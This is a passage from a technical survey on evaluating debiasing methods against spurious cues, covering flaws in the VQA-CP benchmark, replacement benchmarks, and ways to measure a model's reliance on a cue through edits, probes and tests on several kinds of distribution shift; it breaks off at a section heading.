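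Agrawal and colleagues found that every existing model they tried did much worse on VQA-CP. One widely used network, SAN, scored 52.0% on VQA v2 and 25.0% on VQA-CP. They trained SAN separately for each score, using that dataset's own training set, and later papers did the same.

### Three faults in its use

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most methods developed for VQA-CP exploited the known construction of the split. Some did so openly by using the question type, the label that determined the shift. For example, Learned-Mixin (LMH) trains its main model alongside a bias-only model made up of the answer frequencies for each question type, which builds in knowledge of which cue will fail. Such a method would need reworking if the bias came from another source, such as the objects in the picture.

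Almost all the methods also used the test set for model selection, because VQA-CP has no validation set. The choice of hyperparameters and stopping point greatly affected test accuracy on yes/no and number questions. Some kinds of random guessing do better on these questions than a trained network, so a model may score highest early in training, before it has learned much. Researchers who keep the checkpoint with the best test score can therefore unintentionally exploit the reversed answers.

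The remaining fault concerns standard accuracy. To show that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2 and tested it on the VQA v2 validation set. For an ordinary network, the accuracies in percent were:

| Trained on | Tested on held-out VQA-CP training data | Tested on the VQA-CP test set | Tested on the VQA v2 validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP training set | SS = 64.73 | ST = 38.82 | – |
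| VQA v2 training set | – | – | 59.93 |

Researchers usually compared 38.82 with 59.93, which come from two models on two different test sets. This left out SS, the accuracy of the VQA-CP-trained model on new examples that resemble its training data. They could not measure SS on the VQA v2 validation set, because many of its questions are in the VQA-CP training set. They could have held out part of the VQA-CP training data instead, as Teney and colleagues did with 8,000 examples. TT is also missing, because VQA-CP has no training set from the shifted condition. The source drop may therefore include some difference in difficulty.

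Retraining matters because a method can behave differently when the answers are more balanced. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. A method that works by avoiding the usual answer has little to avoid on VQA v2, so the results don't show the harm it does on unbalanced data.

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) found each of these faults in most of the 16 methods they checked. By their count, 14 relied on the construction of the split, 14 used the test set for model selection and 15 retrained on VQA v2 to measure standard accuracy.

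### High scores from deliberately useless methods

Teney and colleagues built several simple methods to show how much these practices could hide. One looks only at the question type and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training:

P(guess a | question type) ∝ 1 / P_train(a | question type)

Suppose that 95% of the training answers for some question type are "no" and 5% are "yes". The inverses of these frequencies are about 1.05 and 20, so the method answers "yes" 95% of the time. It ignores the rarest answers, which would otherwise receive very high probabilities.

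On the shifted test, inverted guessing scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions. The best published results in the comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%. Inverted guessing scored 0.02% on the remaining questions, labeled "other", because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

On held-out VQA-CP training data, inverted guessing answered 55.36% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 70.10% for guessing in proportion to the training answers. When both methods were retrained using VQA v2 instead, inverted guessing scored 64.11% and proportional guessing scored 65.55%, so the gap between them shrank from 14.74 percentage points to 1.44.

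Another method uses the ordinary network but discards its highest-scoring answer and gives the second-highest. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions in the shifted test from 42.98% to 82.44%, although the network had learned nothing new.

The last method, the random-image regulariser, resembles published debiasing methods more closely. It shows the network each training question twice, once with the right picture and once with a random one, and adds a penalty to the loss:

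loss = ordinary loss with the right picture + λ × (probability of the correct answer with a random picture)

The idea is sensible because a random picture gives the network no evidence for the correct answer. But a large λ also makes the network less likely to give the answers that are usually right for that type of question and more likely to give others, which raises accuracy on the reversed test.

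The overall accuracies, in percent, and the relative drops calculated from SS and ST were:

| Method | Held-out VQA-CP training data (SS) | VQA-CP test (ST) | VQA v2 after retraining | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing in proportion to training answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 31.98 | 72% |
| Inverted guessing | 24.35 | 31.81 | 27.52 | −31% |
| Ordinary network | 64.73 | 38.82 | 59.93 | 40% |
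| Ordinary network, top answer removed | 30.90 | 40.61 | 31.84 | −31% |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 59.22 | 14% |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 57.24 | −2% |

Inverted guessing and removing the top answer look the most robust when methods are compared by relative drop, even though inverted guessing answers less than a third of the shifted test correctly. A model that ignores the cue has a drop of zero in the toy example with uninformative colour. A clearly negative drop suggests that a method uses the cue in reverse, unless the shifted test is easier.

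The change in ST alone would not have revealed the problem either. It rules out inverted guessing, which scores 7 points below the ordinary network, but removing the top answer gains 1.8 points and the regulariser at its highest setting gains 16.6. In SS, however, removing the top answer loses 33.8 points and the regulariser loses 10.5. The usual practice of retraining on VQA v2 makes the regulariser's loss appear to be only 2.7 points, about a quarter of its loss in SS.

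Results for each question type show where the regulariser's gain came from. The accuracies imply that yes/no questions make up about 29% of the shifted test, number questions 15% and "other" questions 56%. At λ = 12, the contributions to the overall gain are:

| Question type | Ordinary network | Regulariser, λ = 12 | Contribution to the overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 42.98 | 83.89 | 11.9 |
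| Number | 12.18 | 41.60 | 4.5 |
| Other | 43.95 | 44.20 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the gain is on the two question types where inverted guessing also does well. The regulariser scores 83.89% on yes/no questions, about the same as the guesser's 83.25%.

Teney and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can classify questions into the three types with more than 99% accuracy. One could therefore use inverted guessing for the yes/no and number questions and an ordinary network for the rest. With the accuracies above, this would score about 56% overall, compared with 52.0% for the best published method in the comparison.

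### What survives on "other" questions

At moderate settings, the regulariser did produce some gain on the questions that are hardest to guess. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on "other" questions alone, accuracy in percent depended on λ as follows:

| λ | Held-out VQA-CP training data | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 59.14 | 45.96 |
| 2 | 57.52 | 47.85 |
| 4 | 56.89 | 47.95 |
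| 8 | 54.93 | 47.01 |
| 12 | 53.27 | 46.20 |

At λ = 4, the network gains 2.0 points on the shifted test and loses 2.3 points on standard data. Successful debiasing can produce this pattern, as residual fitting did in the toy example. At higher λ, accuracy falls on both tests. A researcher using the overall score would have chosen λ = 12, which gives up most of the gain on "other" questions for better results on yes/no and number questions.

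The evidence for this gain is still weak. Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the training epoch by test accuracy, and λ = 4 is the best of several settings on the test set. They give no margins of error for these figures.

Two published methods did comparably well on "other" questions. Unshuffling raised shifted accuracy from 43.33% to 48.06% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.8 points, although it works best on VQA-CP when it receives the question type. Gradient supervision, which learns from counterfactual examples, raised both accuracies by about 1.4 points. The difference in differences is therefore close to zero, so the improvement, though real, may have little to do with the biased cue.

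### Recommendations and replacement tests

For researchers who continue to use VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on both standard and shifted data, with a random 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training data as the standard test. They also advised researchers to concentrate on "other" questions and to tune baselines as carefully as new methods. They said that a regulariser's effect should grow with its weight and that small gains should be reported as averages over several runs. For future benchmarks, they wanted several kinds and strengths of shift, results for each one instead of a single total, and counterfactual examples.

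New benchmarks soon fixed many of these problems. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which keeps the ordinary training set of GQA, a dataset with automatically generated questions about real photographs. Kervadec and colleagues sort the validation and test questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of roses, and keep the groups where some answers are much more common than others. They score the same model separately on common and rare answers. Because the validation set is divided in the same way as the test set, nobody needs to tune on the test set.

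One test of whether rare answers reveal bias compared two copies of a network, one trained on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. Overall accuracy differed by less than a point (60.7% against 59.8%), but accuracy on rare answers differed by 3.5 points. With a stricter definition of rare, the gap grew to 6.3 points.

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) kept the original VQA v2 split. They searched the training set for simple rules, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. Their test, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Any model trained on VQA v2 can be tested on VQA-CE without retraining.

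To build VQA-VS, Si and colleagues randomly divided the VQA v2 questions into training, validation and standard test sets. They then selected rare answers from the standard test set in nine ways, based on the question type, other words in the question, objects in the picture or combinations of these. Unlike Kervadec and colleagues, they selected models only on standard validation data, because a developer would not know the shift in advance.

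Debiasing methods that did well on VQA-CP gained little or nothing on these tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same network without the method:

| Method | VQA-CP test | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE | VQA-VS, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | +12.3 | −9.9 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| SSL | +16.0 | – | – | −1.2 |
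| Random-image regulariser | +15.6 | – | +0.5 | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Kervadec and colleagues used a slightly different form of Learned-Mixin and Si and colleagues applied RUBi to a different network. Even so, the largest gain outside VQA-CP is half a point. The results for SSL, which trains on mismatched pictures and questions, also show the effect of tuning on the test set. SSL scored 0.2 points above the ordinary network when Si and colleagues selected models on the shifted test sets, but 1.2 points below it when they selected on standard validation data.

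As with the relative drop, a smaller gap between accuracy on common and rare answers in GQA-OOD is not always an improvement. Learned-Mixin narrowed the gap from 7.0 points to 3.7, but it scored lower than the ordinary network on both common answers (35.9% against 49.1%) and rare ones (32.2% against 42.1%).

A method may fail these tests because they target other cues, so failure does not prove that it had no effect on the cue in VQA-CP. But VQA-VS includes a test based on question type, the cue that VQA-CP reverses. Learned-Mixin's accuracy rose only 0.9 points on that test and fell 8.3 points on the standard test.

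### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a replacement, and many still use VQA-CP much as they did before 2020. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) repeated the complaints about the predictable answers and the missing validation set, and called for datasets with both standard and shifted tests. Others have copied VQA-CP's design for medical datasets. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025) evaluates its method on SLAKE-CP and VQA-RAD-CP, versions of SLAKE and VQA-RAD that test for language bias.

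*Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes VQA-CP as a main benchmark for studying bias. Its method scores 60.2% on VQA-CP and 63.9% on VQA v2, which the paper uses to measure standard accuracy. The results table lists the random-image regulariser as a competing method, although Teney and colleagues built it to show how easily a method could inflate its score. The table also lists the regulariser at 57.24% on the older version of VQA-CP, but Teney and colleagues reported that figure for VQA v2 after retraining.

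*Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) raises the accuracy of an ordinary network on VQA-CP from 39.8% to 61.9%. Accuracy rises from 42.7% to 89.2% on yes/no questions, from 12.2% to 52.6% on number questions and from 45.8% to 50.2% on "other" questions. With the same shares of question types as before, yes/no and number questions account for about 20 of the 22 points. The 4.4-point gain on "other" questions is harder to explain by inverted guessing, but Zhao and Jiang's main results do not include accuracy on held-out VQA-CP training data, so it is unclear how much accuracy the method loses there. They also use VQA-CP accuracy, which ranges from 41.4% to 60.0%, to identify the best of seven weights for one part of their loss.

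They are more open than many about standard accuracy. Their method scores 58.1% after retraining on VQA v2, compared with 63.5% for the ordinary network, and they criticise papers that omit this figure. Two of the three 2025 methods in their comparison have no VQA v2 result. But a retrained model's score can understate the loss in standard accuracy, as it did with the regulariser.

*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) comes closer to the recommendations. It fine-tunes models on the VQA v2 training set, selects them on the VQA v2 validation set and tests them on several kinds of shift, including VQA-CP. However, VQA-CP's test questions come from the merged training and validation data of VQA v2, about two thirds of which is training data. *FRAMES-VQA* lists 219,928 VQA-CP questions, which matches the size of the whole test set. A model fine-tuned on VQA v2 has therefore probably seen many of these questions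 and their answers in training.

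## Checking whether the model relies less on the biased cue

On VQA-CP, the random-image regulariser raised accuracy mainly by changing how often the network gave each answer. Accuracy on shifted data can also rise because of regularisation, or because the model has switched to another cue that still works in the shifted test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that debiasing methods do not show which cues a trained model uses. Researchers have to test that separately.

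Four models of the toy data show the problem (all figures in percent, except the gap, which is in points):

| Model | Accuracy when colour is right | Accuracy when colour is wrong | Gap | Predictions that change when the colour is switched | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Follows colour on half the images, shape on the rest | 92.5 | 42.5 | 50 | 50 | 67.5 |
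| Follows shape on half the images, guesses on the rest | 67.5 | 67.5 | 0 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Follows shape | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The two middle models have the same shifted accuracy, but only one of them uses colour. We can tell which one by comparing each model's accuracy when colour points to the right answer with its accuracy when colour points to the wrong one, or by switching the colour of each object and counting the changed predictions. A reliance measure doesn't replace accuracy, though. The model that guesses half the time does as well on it as the shape model, because its guesses stay the same when only the colour changes.

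### Comparing accuracy with and without the cue

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, compared accuracy in this way for question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They examined seven suspected cues in SQuAD, a widely used dataset for this task. One is the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, since models tend to choose answers close to such words. Their measure, which they call prediction bias, has five steps:

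1. Write a program that computes the cue for every test question, such as the distance in words.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions into two groups.
3. Draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group, and measure how often the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.
4. Take the lower end of the 95% range for the better group and subtract the upper end for the worse group. A negative result counts as zero.
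5. Repeat with other thresholds and keep the largest difference.

Step 4 makes the measure cautious, although searching for the largest difference in step 5 partly offsets this.

One group of questions may also be harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues calculated the same measure for people, using SQuAD questions that several annotators had answered. For answer length, BERT had a prediction bias of 12.5 points and people had 13.6, so long answers are probably just harder to mark exactly. For word distance, BERT's bias was 8.6 points but people's was only 0.3, so difficulty explains very little of BERT's bias.

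They then trained BERT with three debiasing methods, aiming each one at six cues in turn. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until the two groups are equally large. Learned-Mixin uses a bias-only model, as on VQA-CP. Confidence regularisation teaches the model to be less confident on examples that a bias-only model finds easy. The averages over the six cues were:

| Training | Prediction bias for the targeted cue (points) | Accuracy on the worse group (%) | Change in F1 on three other datasets (points) |
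|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| Learned-Mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |

Learned-Mixin reduced measured reliance on the biased cue the most and did worst on the other datasets. Confidence regularisation was the only method that improved performance on those datasets, and it left reliance almost unchanged. When applied to the word-distance cue, it raised average F1 on them by 2.8 points even though prediction bias increased from 8.6 to 9.7. Reduced reliance therefore cannot explain these gains.

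The likely reason is that question-answering datasets share cues. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on TriviaQA, one of the three other datasets, and tested it on SQuAD. Its prediction bias for word distance was 5.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the same model trained on SQuAD. If a cue also works in the new dataset, a model doesn't lose accuracy there by using it. Reducing reliance on the cue could still help on a test in which the cue misleads.

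Learned-Mixin's result for answer length shows why the accuracy column matters. Prediction bias fell from 12.5 to 0.9 points, far below the human figure, but accuracy on the worse group rose by only 1.4 points. Most of the reduction must have come from lower accuracy on the better group. When Learned-Mixin instead targeted the similarity between question and answer, that bias fell by 2.6 points, but the biases for answer length and word distance rose by 3.0 and 2.2 points.

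### Editing the cue out of an example

Examples with and without a cue usually differ in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each example with an edited copy of itself. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with UNMASK, an automated procedure for text classifiers:

1. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short program that returns true or false. For MNLI, statistical filters cut 625 proposals to 10 patterns that predict a label.
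2. The researchers check whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present and that label is wrong.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label.
4. The researchers measure how the classifier's probability for the associated label changes: Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).
5. They conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if the average fall exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

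If BERT gives "entailment" a probability of 90% before the edit and 75% after it, Δp is −15 points. Because the test is paired, differences in difficulty between examples cancel out.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. Five of them illustrate the range, with Δp averaged over three BERT models:

| Pattern | Associated label | Δp (points) | Confirmed on |
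|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | Both |
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | Neither |

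The last pattern had the strongest association with its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that a model need not use a strongly predictive cue. That is true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it, because the average fall on BERT was nearly as large as for negation words and the test had only 27 pairs of examples, compared with 421 for negation. A larger sample might well have confirmed the fall.

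The procedure does not always find reliance. On two collections of film reviews, it found none for any of the 13 patterns tested. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label well, but removing them while preserving the reviewer's opinion barely changed BERT's predictions. These words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect, and the edited reviews still expressed it in other ways.

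*HullProbe* (2026) provides further evidence from data in which researchers planted the cue and so knew what a biased model would use. It tests ship classifiers by changing the hull's colour. Across 35 configurations that included five debiasing methods, the share of correct predictions that the edit changed correlated at −0.97 with worst-group accuracy. This strong correlation supports the edit test as a measure of reliance, though natural cues are messier than planted ones.

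### Measured reliance, HANS and other tasks

With natural text, less measured reliance did not always bring better shifted accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava's largest gain on HANS came from a product-of-experts method similar to residual fitting, with extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, a gain of 12.58 points, and cost little accuracy on MNLI. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained 4.1 points. For a few simpler methods, they also measured how far debiasing reduced the average size of Δp on BERT:

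| Training | Reduction in measured reliance | Accuracy on HANS | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| DFR, last layer only | 62% | No gain | 37.9% |
| DFR, whole network | 62% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 52% | 63.8% | 71.3% |

Retraining only the last layer reduced measured reliance as much as any other method, but it didn't help on HANS and greatly lowered worst-group accuracy. The measured reduction may be misleading because Δp also shrinks when a model becomes less certain about everything. If the two probabilities in the earlier example fell from 90% and 75% to 50% and 45%, Δp would go from −15 points to −5, and measured reliance would fall by two thirds even though the model had not learned to use anything better. The reduction from the product of experts varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 23 points), so its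 lower average is not evidence that the method suppresses cues less.

Ravuru and Srivastava then gave the NLI models new tasks without further training. For each possible answer, the model estimated the probability that the text entailed it. The results for Just Train Twice (JTT) on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, went in opposite directions, and they were also the reverse of its results on HANS:

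| Model | Change on HANS (points) | AG-News, ordinary training | AG-News, JTT | Change on AG-News (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +5.8 | 66.8% | 54.2% | −12.6 |
| RoBERTa | −2.0 | 57.6% | 66.5% | +9.0 |

Choosing a method by its gain on HANS would mean using JTT with BERT but not with RoBERTa. On AG-News, however, JTT lowered BERT's accuracy and raised RoBERTa's. The loss on BERT is uncertain, because JTT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.8 points over only three runs. The gain on RoBERTa is much clearer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On film reviews, JTT improved both models by 2 to 3 points, while most of the other debiasing methods slightly reduced accuracy on the new tasks.

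### When an edit changes more than the cue

An edit test depends on the quality of its edits. A reviewer examined 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The procedure usually removes all the patterns in an example together, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns one at a time from online comments, one of the ten patterns that BERT had seemed to use no longer passed the test.

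An edit can also remove too little of the cue. One MNLI hypothesis denied that temples in Nepal could be pagodas "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counted the negation pattern as removed because the new words were not on its list, but the sentence still contains a negation. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "no", this pair would understate its reliance on negation.

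Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for unwanted changes by editing twice. They study reward models, and find that a language model asked to change only the sentiment of an answer may also fix its typos. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for correct spelling, and the original answer is negative and misspelled:

| Version of the answer | Sentiment | Spelling | Reward |
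|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Wrong | 0 |
| Rewritten as positive | Positive | Correct | 3 |
| Rewritten again as negative | Negative | Correct | 1 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 3 points, which includes the effect of the spelling. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives the correct effect, 2 points. This works on average if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to that of the sentiment. It would fail if, for instance, the language model always made an answer longer when making it more positive and shorter when making it more negative.

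Removing a necessary cue, such as "not" in an NLI hypothesis, changes the correct label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define necessity as the probability that the correct label changes when the cue does. When this probability is high, a changed prediction does not indicate bias. The model is biased if it treats such a cue as sufficient, predicting contradiction from "not" whatever the rest of the sentence means. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) applies this distinction to VQA and scores sufficiency as the percentage of a model's certainty that comes from the spurious part of the input.

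To test sufficiency in text, researchers must keep the cue and change the words around it, as HANS does with word overlap, but the new words can make the examples harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI pairs in which over 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. On the non-entailments, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so unfamiliar grammar probably explains part of the lower scores on HANS.

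### Replacing the method's information with noise

Another check concerns the method instead of the finished model. Besides training HINT on random regions, Shrestha and colleagues ran the same control on SCR, a second method that trains VQA models to use the relevant parts of a picture. They also tried the reverse of the human annotations, which directs the network to the parts people considered irrelevant. Accuracy on VQA-CP, in percent, was:

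| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, redrawn in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between kinds of region was statistically significant. The versions of each method also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more of them. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that both methods work by making the network forget the usual answers. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% accuracy.

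The relevant regions had some effect on what the networks used. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random regions, but accuracy on VQA-CP was not.

Poor annotations may partly explain Shrestha and colleagues' results. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments underrate visual grounding methods, because many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them. In GQA, the usual way of matching objects to annotated regions marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning finds only 2.6. If half of the objects marked as relevant are irrelevant, it is less surprising that random objects can replace them. The results therefore do not rule out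 that better annotations would help.

A more direct test removes parts of the picture from a trained model's input. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs each question with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. It counts an answer as properly grounded if the answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

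### Probing the model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for the cue inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that receives the network's internal representation of an input and must predict whether the cue is present. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on a dataset such as MNLI, with and without debiasing, and freeze it.
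2. Collect equal numbers of examples with and without the cue, such as complete word overlap.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two apart from BERT's representations.
4. Measure how easily it learns to do so.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure for step 4, because a probe may become accurate only after seeing many examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore used compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the cue labels without the probe divided by the number needed with it. Ten thousand balanced yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits without the probe, so a compression of 4 means they take 2,500 bits with it. A probe that learns quickly makes fewer early mistakes and therefore needs fewer bits.

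Compression mostly rose after debiasing, although it should have fallen if debiasing had removed the cue from the representations. For word overlap in MNLI, it was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Accuracy on the corresponding non-entailments in HANS also rose, from 38.9% to as much as 75.3%. One of the methods gives less weight to examples that a bias-only model confidently gets right, and strengthening it also made the cue easier to extract.

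The general pattern is less certain than it appears from these figures. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated compression with improvement on shifted data for seven combinations of dataset and cue. Six correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and the one for negation words in MNLI was −0.26. None of the seven is statistically significant by itself, because each was calculated from only six to eight models. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while making word overlap slightly harder to extract.

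Mendelson and Belinkov add that easier extraction is not necessarily bad, and Joshi and colleagues explain why. A model that understands "not good" correctly needs to represent "not", and a probe can then detect it. They tested this by comparing word overlap with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks that they had added mostly to neutral pairs. Compression was:

| Training of RoBERTa-large | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
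|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling made the exclamation marks much harder to extract, but it didn't do the same to word overlap, which the model needs. The other two methods hardly changed how easily the exclamation marks could be extracted, so even an irrelevant cue can remain easy to extract after debiasing.

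A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. The shape model in the toy example could represent colour perfectly and never use it. To test whether a model uses a cue, researchers can erase the cue from the representations and see whether the predictions change. When Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap in this way, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments fell sharply, whereas removing the exclamation marks made little difference. The fall is hard to interpret as bias, because relying on overlap alone gives the wrong answer on these examples, so the erased information was apparently helping the model get them right. Ravuru and Srivastava had a similar result with another erasure method, which lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points.

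## Repeating the comparison on several kinds of shift

Tests on shifted data, like edit tests and probes, are limited to cues that somebody has already identified. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), they mainly confirm that a model avoids known cues, and removing those cues can lead the model to exploit unknown ones. Testing on a second and third kind of shift helps to show whether a method removed one cue, replaced it with another or improved generalisation more widely.

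Suppose that every object in the toy data also has a border, whose thickness indicates the correct label 90% of the time in the standard data. Colour is still right 95% of the time and shape 85%, and the three err independently. Any two of these cues outweigh the third, so the best ordinary model goes with the majority. If a debiasing method makes colour useless in training, the best remaining model follows the border, which is more reliable than shape. If the method deals with both cues, the best model follows shape. The accuracies, in percent, are:

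| Training | Standard data | Colour uninformative | Border uninformative | Both uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (majority of the three cues) | 97.4 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 67.5 |
| Colour suppressed (follows the border) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Both suppressed (follows shape) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Someone who tested only with uninformative colour would choose the model that follows the border, because it beats ordinary training by 2.5 points on that test. But that model falls to chance when the border is uninformative. The shape model does slightly worse than ordinary training on each single shift, and beats it, by 17.5 points, only when both cues are uninformative.

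A method may also raise accuracy on every shift, including ones unrelated to either cue, as regularisation can. A gain on one shift is poor evidence of this. For example, Just Train Twice raised BERT's accuracy on HANS but lowered it on news topics.

### Suppressing one image cue can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same swap in trained networks. They named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In their dataset, UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also contains two cues, an urban or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, and neither matches in 0.25% of cases.

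Li and colleagues reported the gap between standard accuracy and accuracy on each kind of misleading image. Adding the gaps back gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Standard | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
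| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With labels for one cue, Group DRO reduced reliance on that cue but increased reliance on the other. Subsampling by object had a more extreme effect, lowering accuracy from 82.3% to 32.9% on images where only the background misleads, while slightly raising it on the hardest images, where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues prefer separate gaps to worst-group accuracy because looking only at the hardest images would have shown just the small gain.

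As with other drops in accuracy, though, a poor model can have small gaps. Subsampling with both labels has small gaps but does badly everywhere, and it leaves only about 1% of the training images.

Methods that guess the cue labels also narrowed one gap while widening the other. With Just Train Twice, which gap narrowed depended on how long the first network trained. After one epoch, that network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Using the one-epoch network narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. Using the two-epoch network widened the background gap to 23.3 points and narrowed the object gap to 5.3.

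Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues designed, did well on all four kinds of image. It trains a separate last layer for each cue, using images with that cue altered, and another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. The method needs no labels for individual images, but its designers must know which cues to alter.

The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet networks associate a watermark with the class "carton", because many training photographs of cartons carry one. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised that network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, and raised the accuracy of the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet by 52. Suppressing texture may have increased reliance on the watermark, but the carton class has only 50 test images, so the 12-point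 difference is six photographs. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer with repainted images, the overall drop in accuracy from the watermark grew by only half a point.

### Why the other cue becomes stronger

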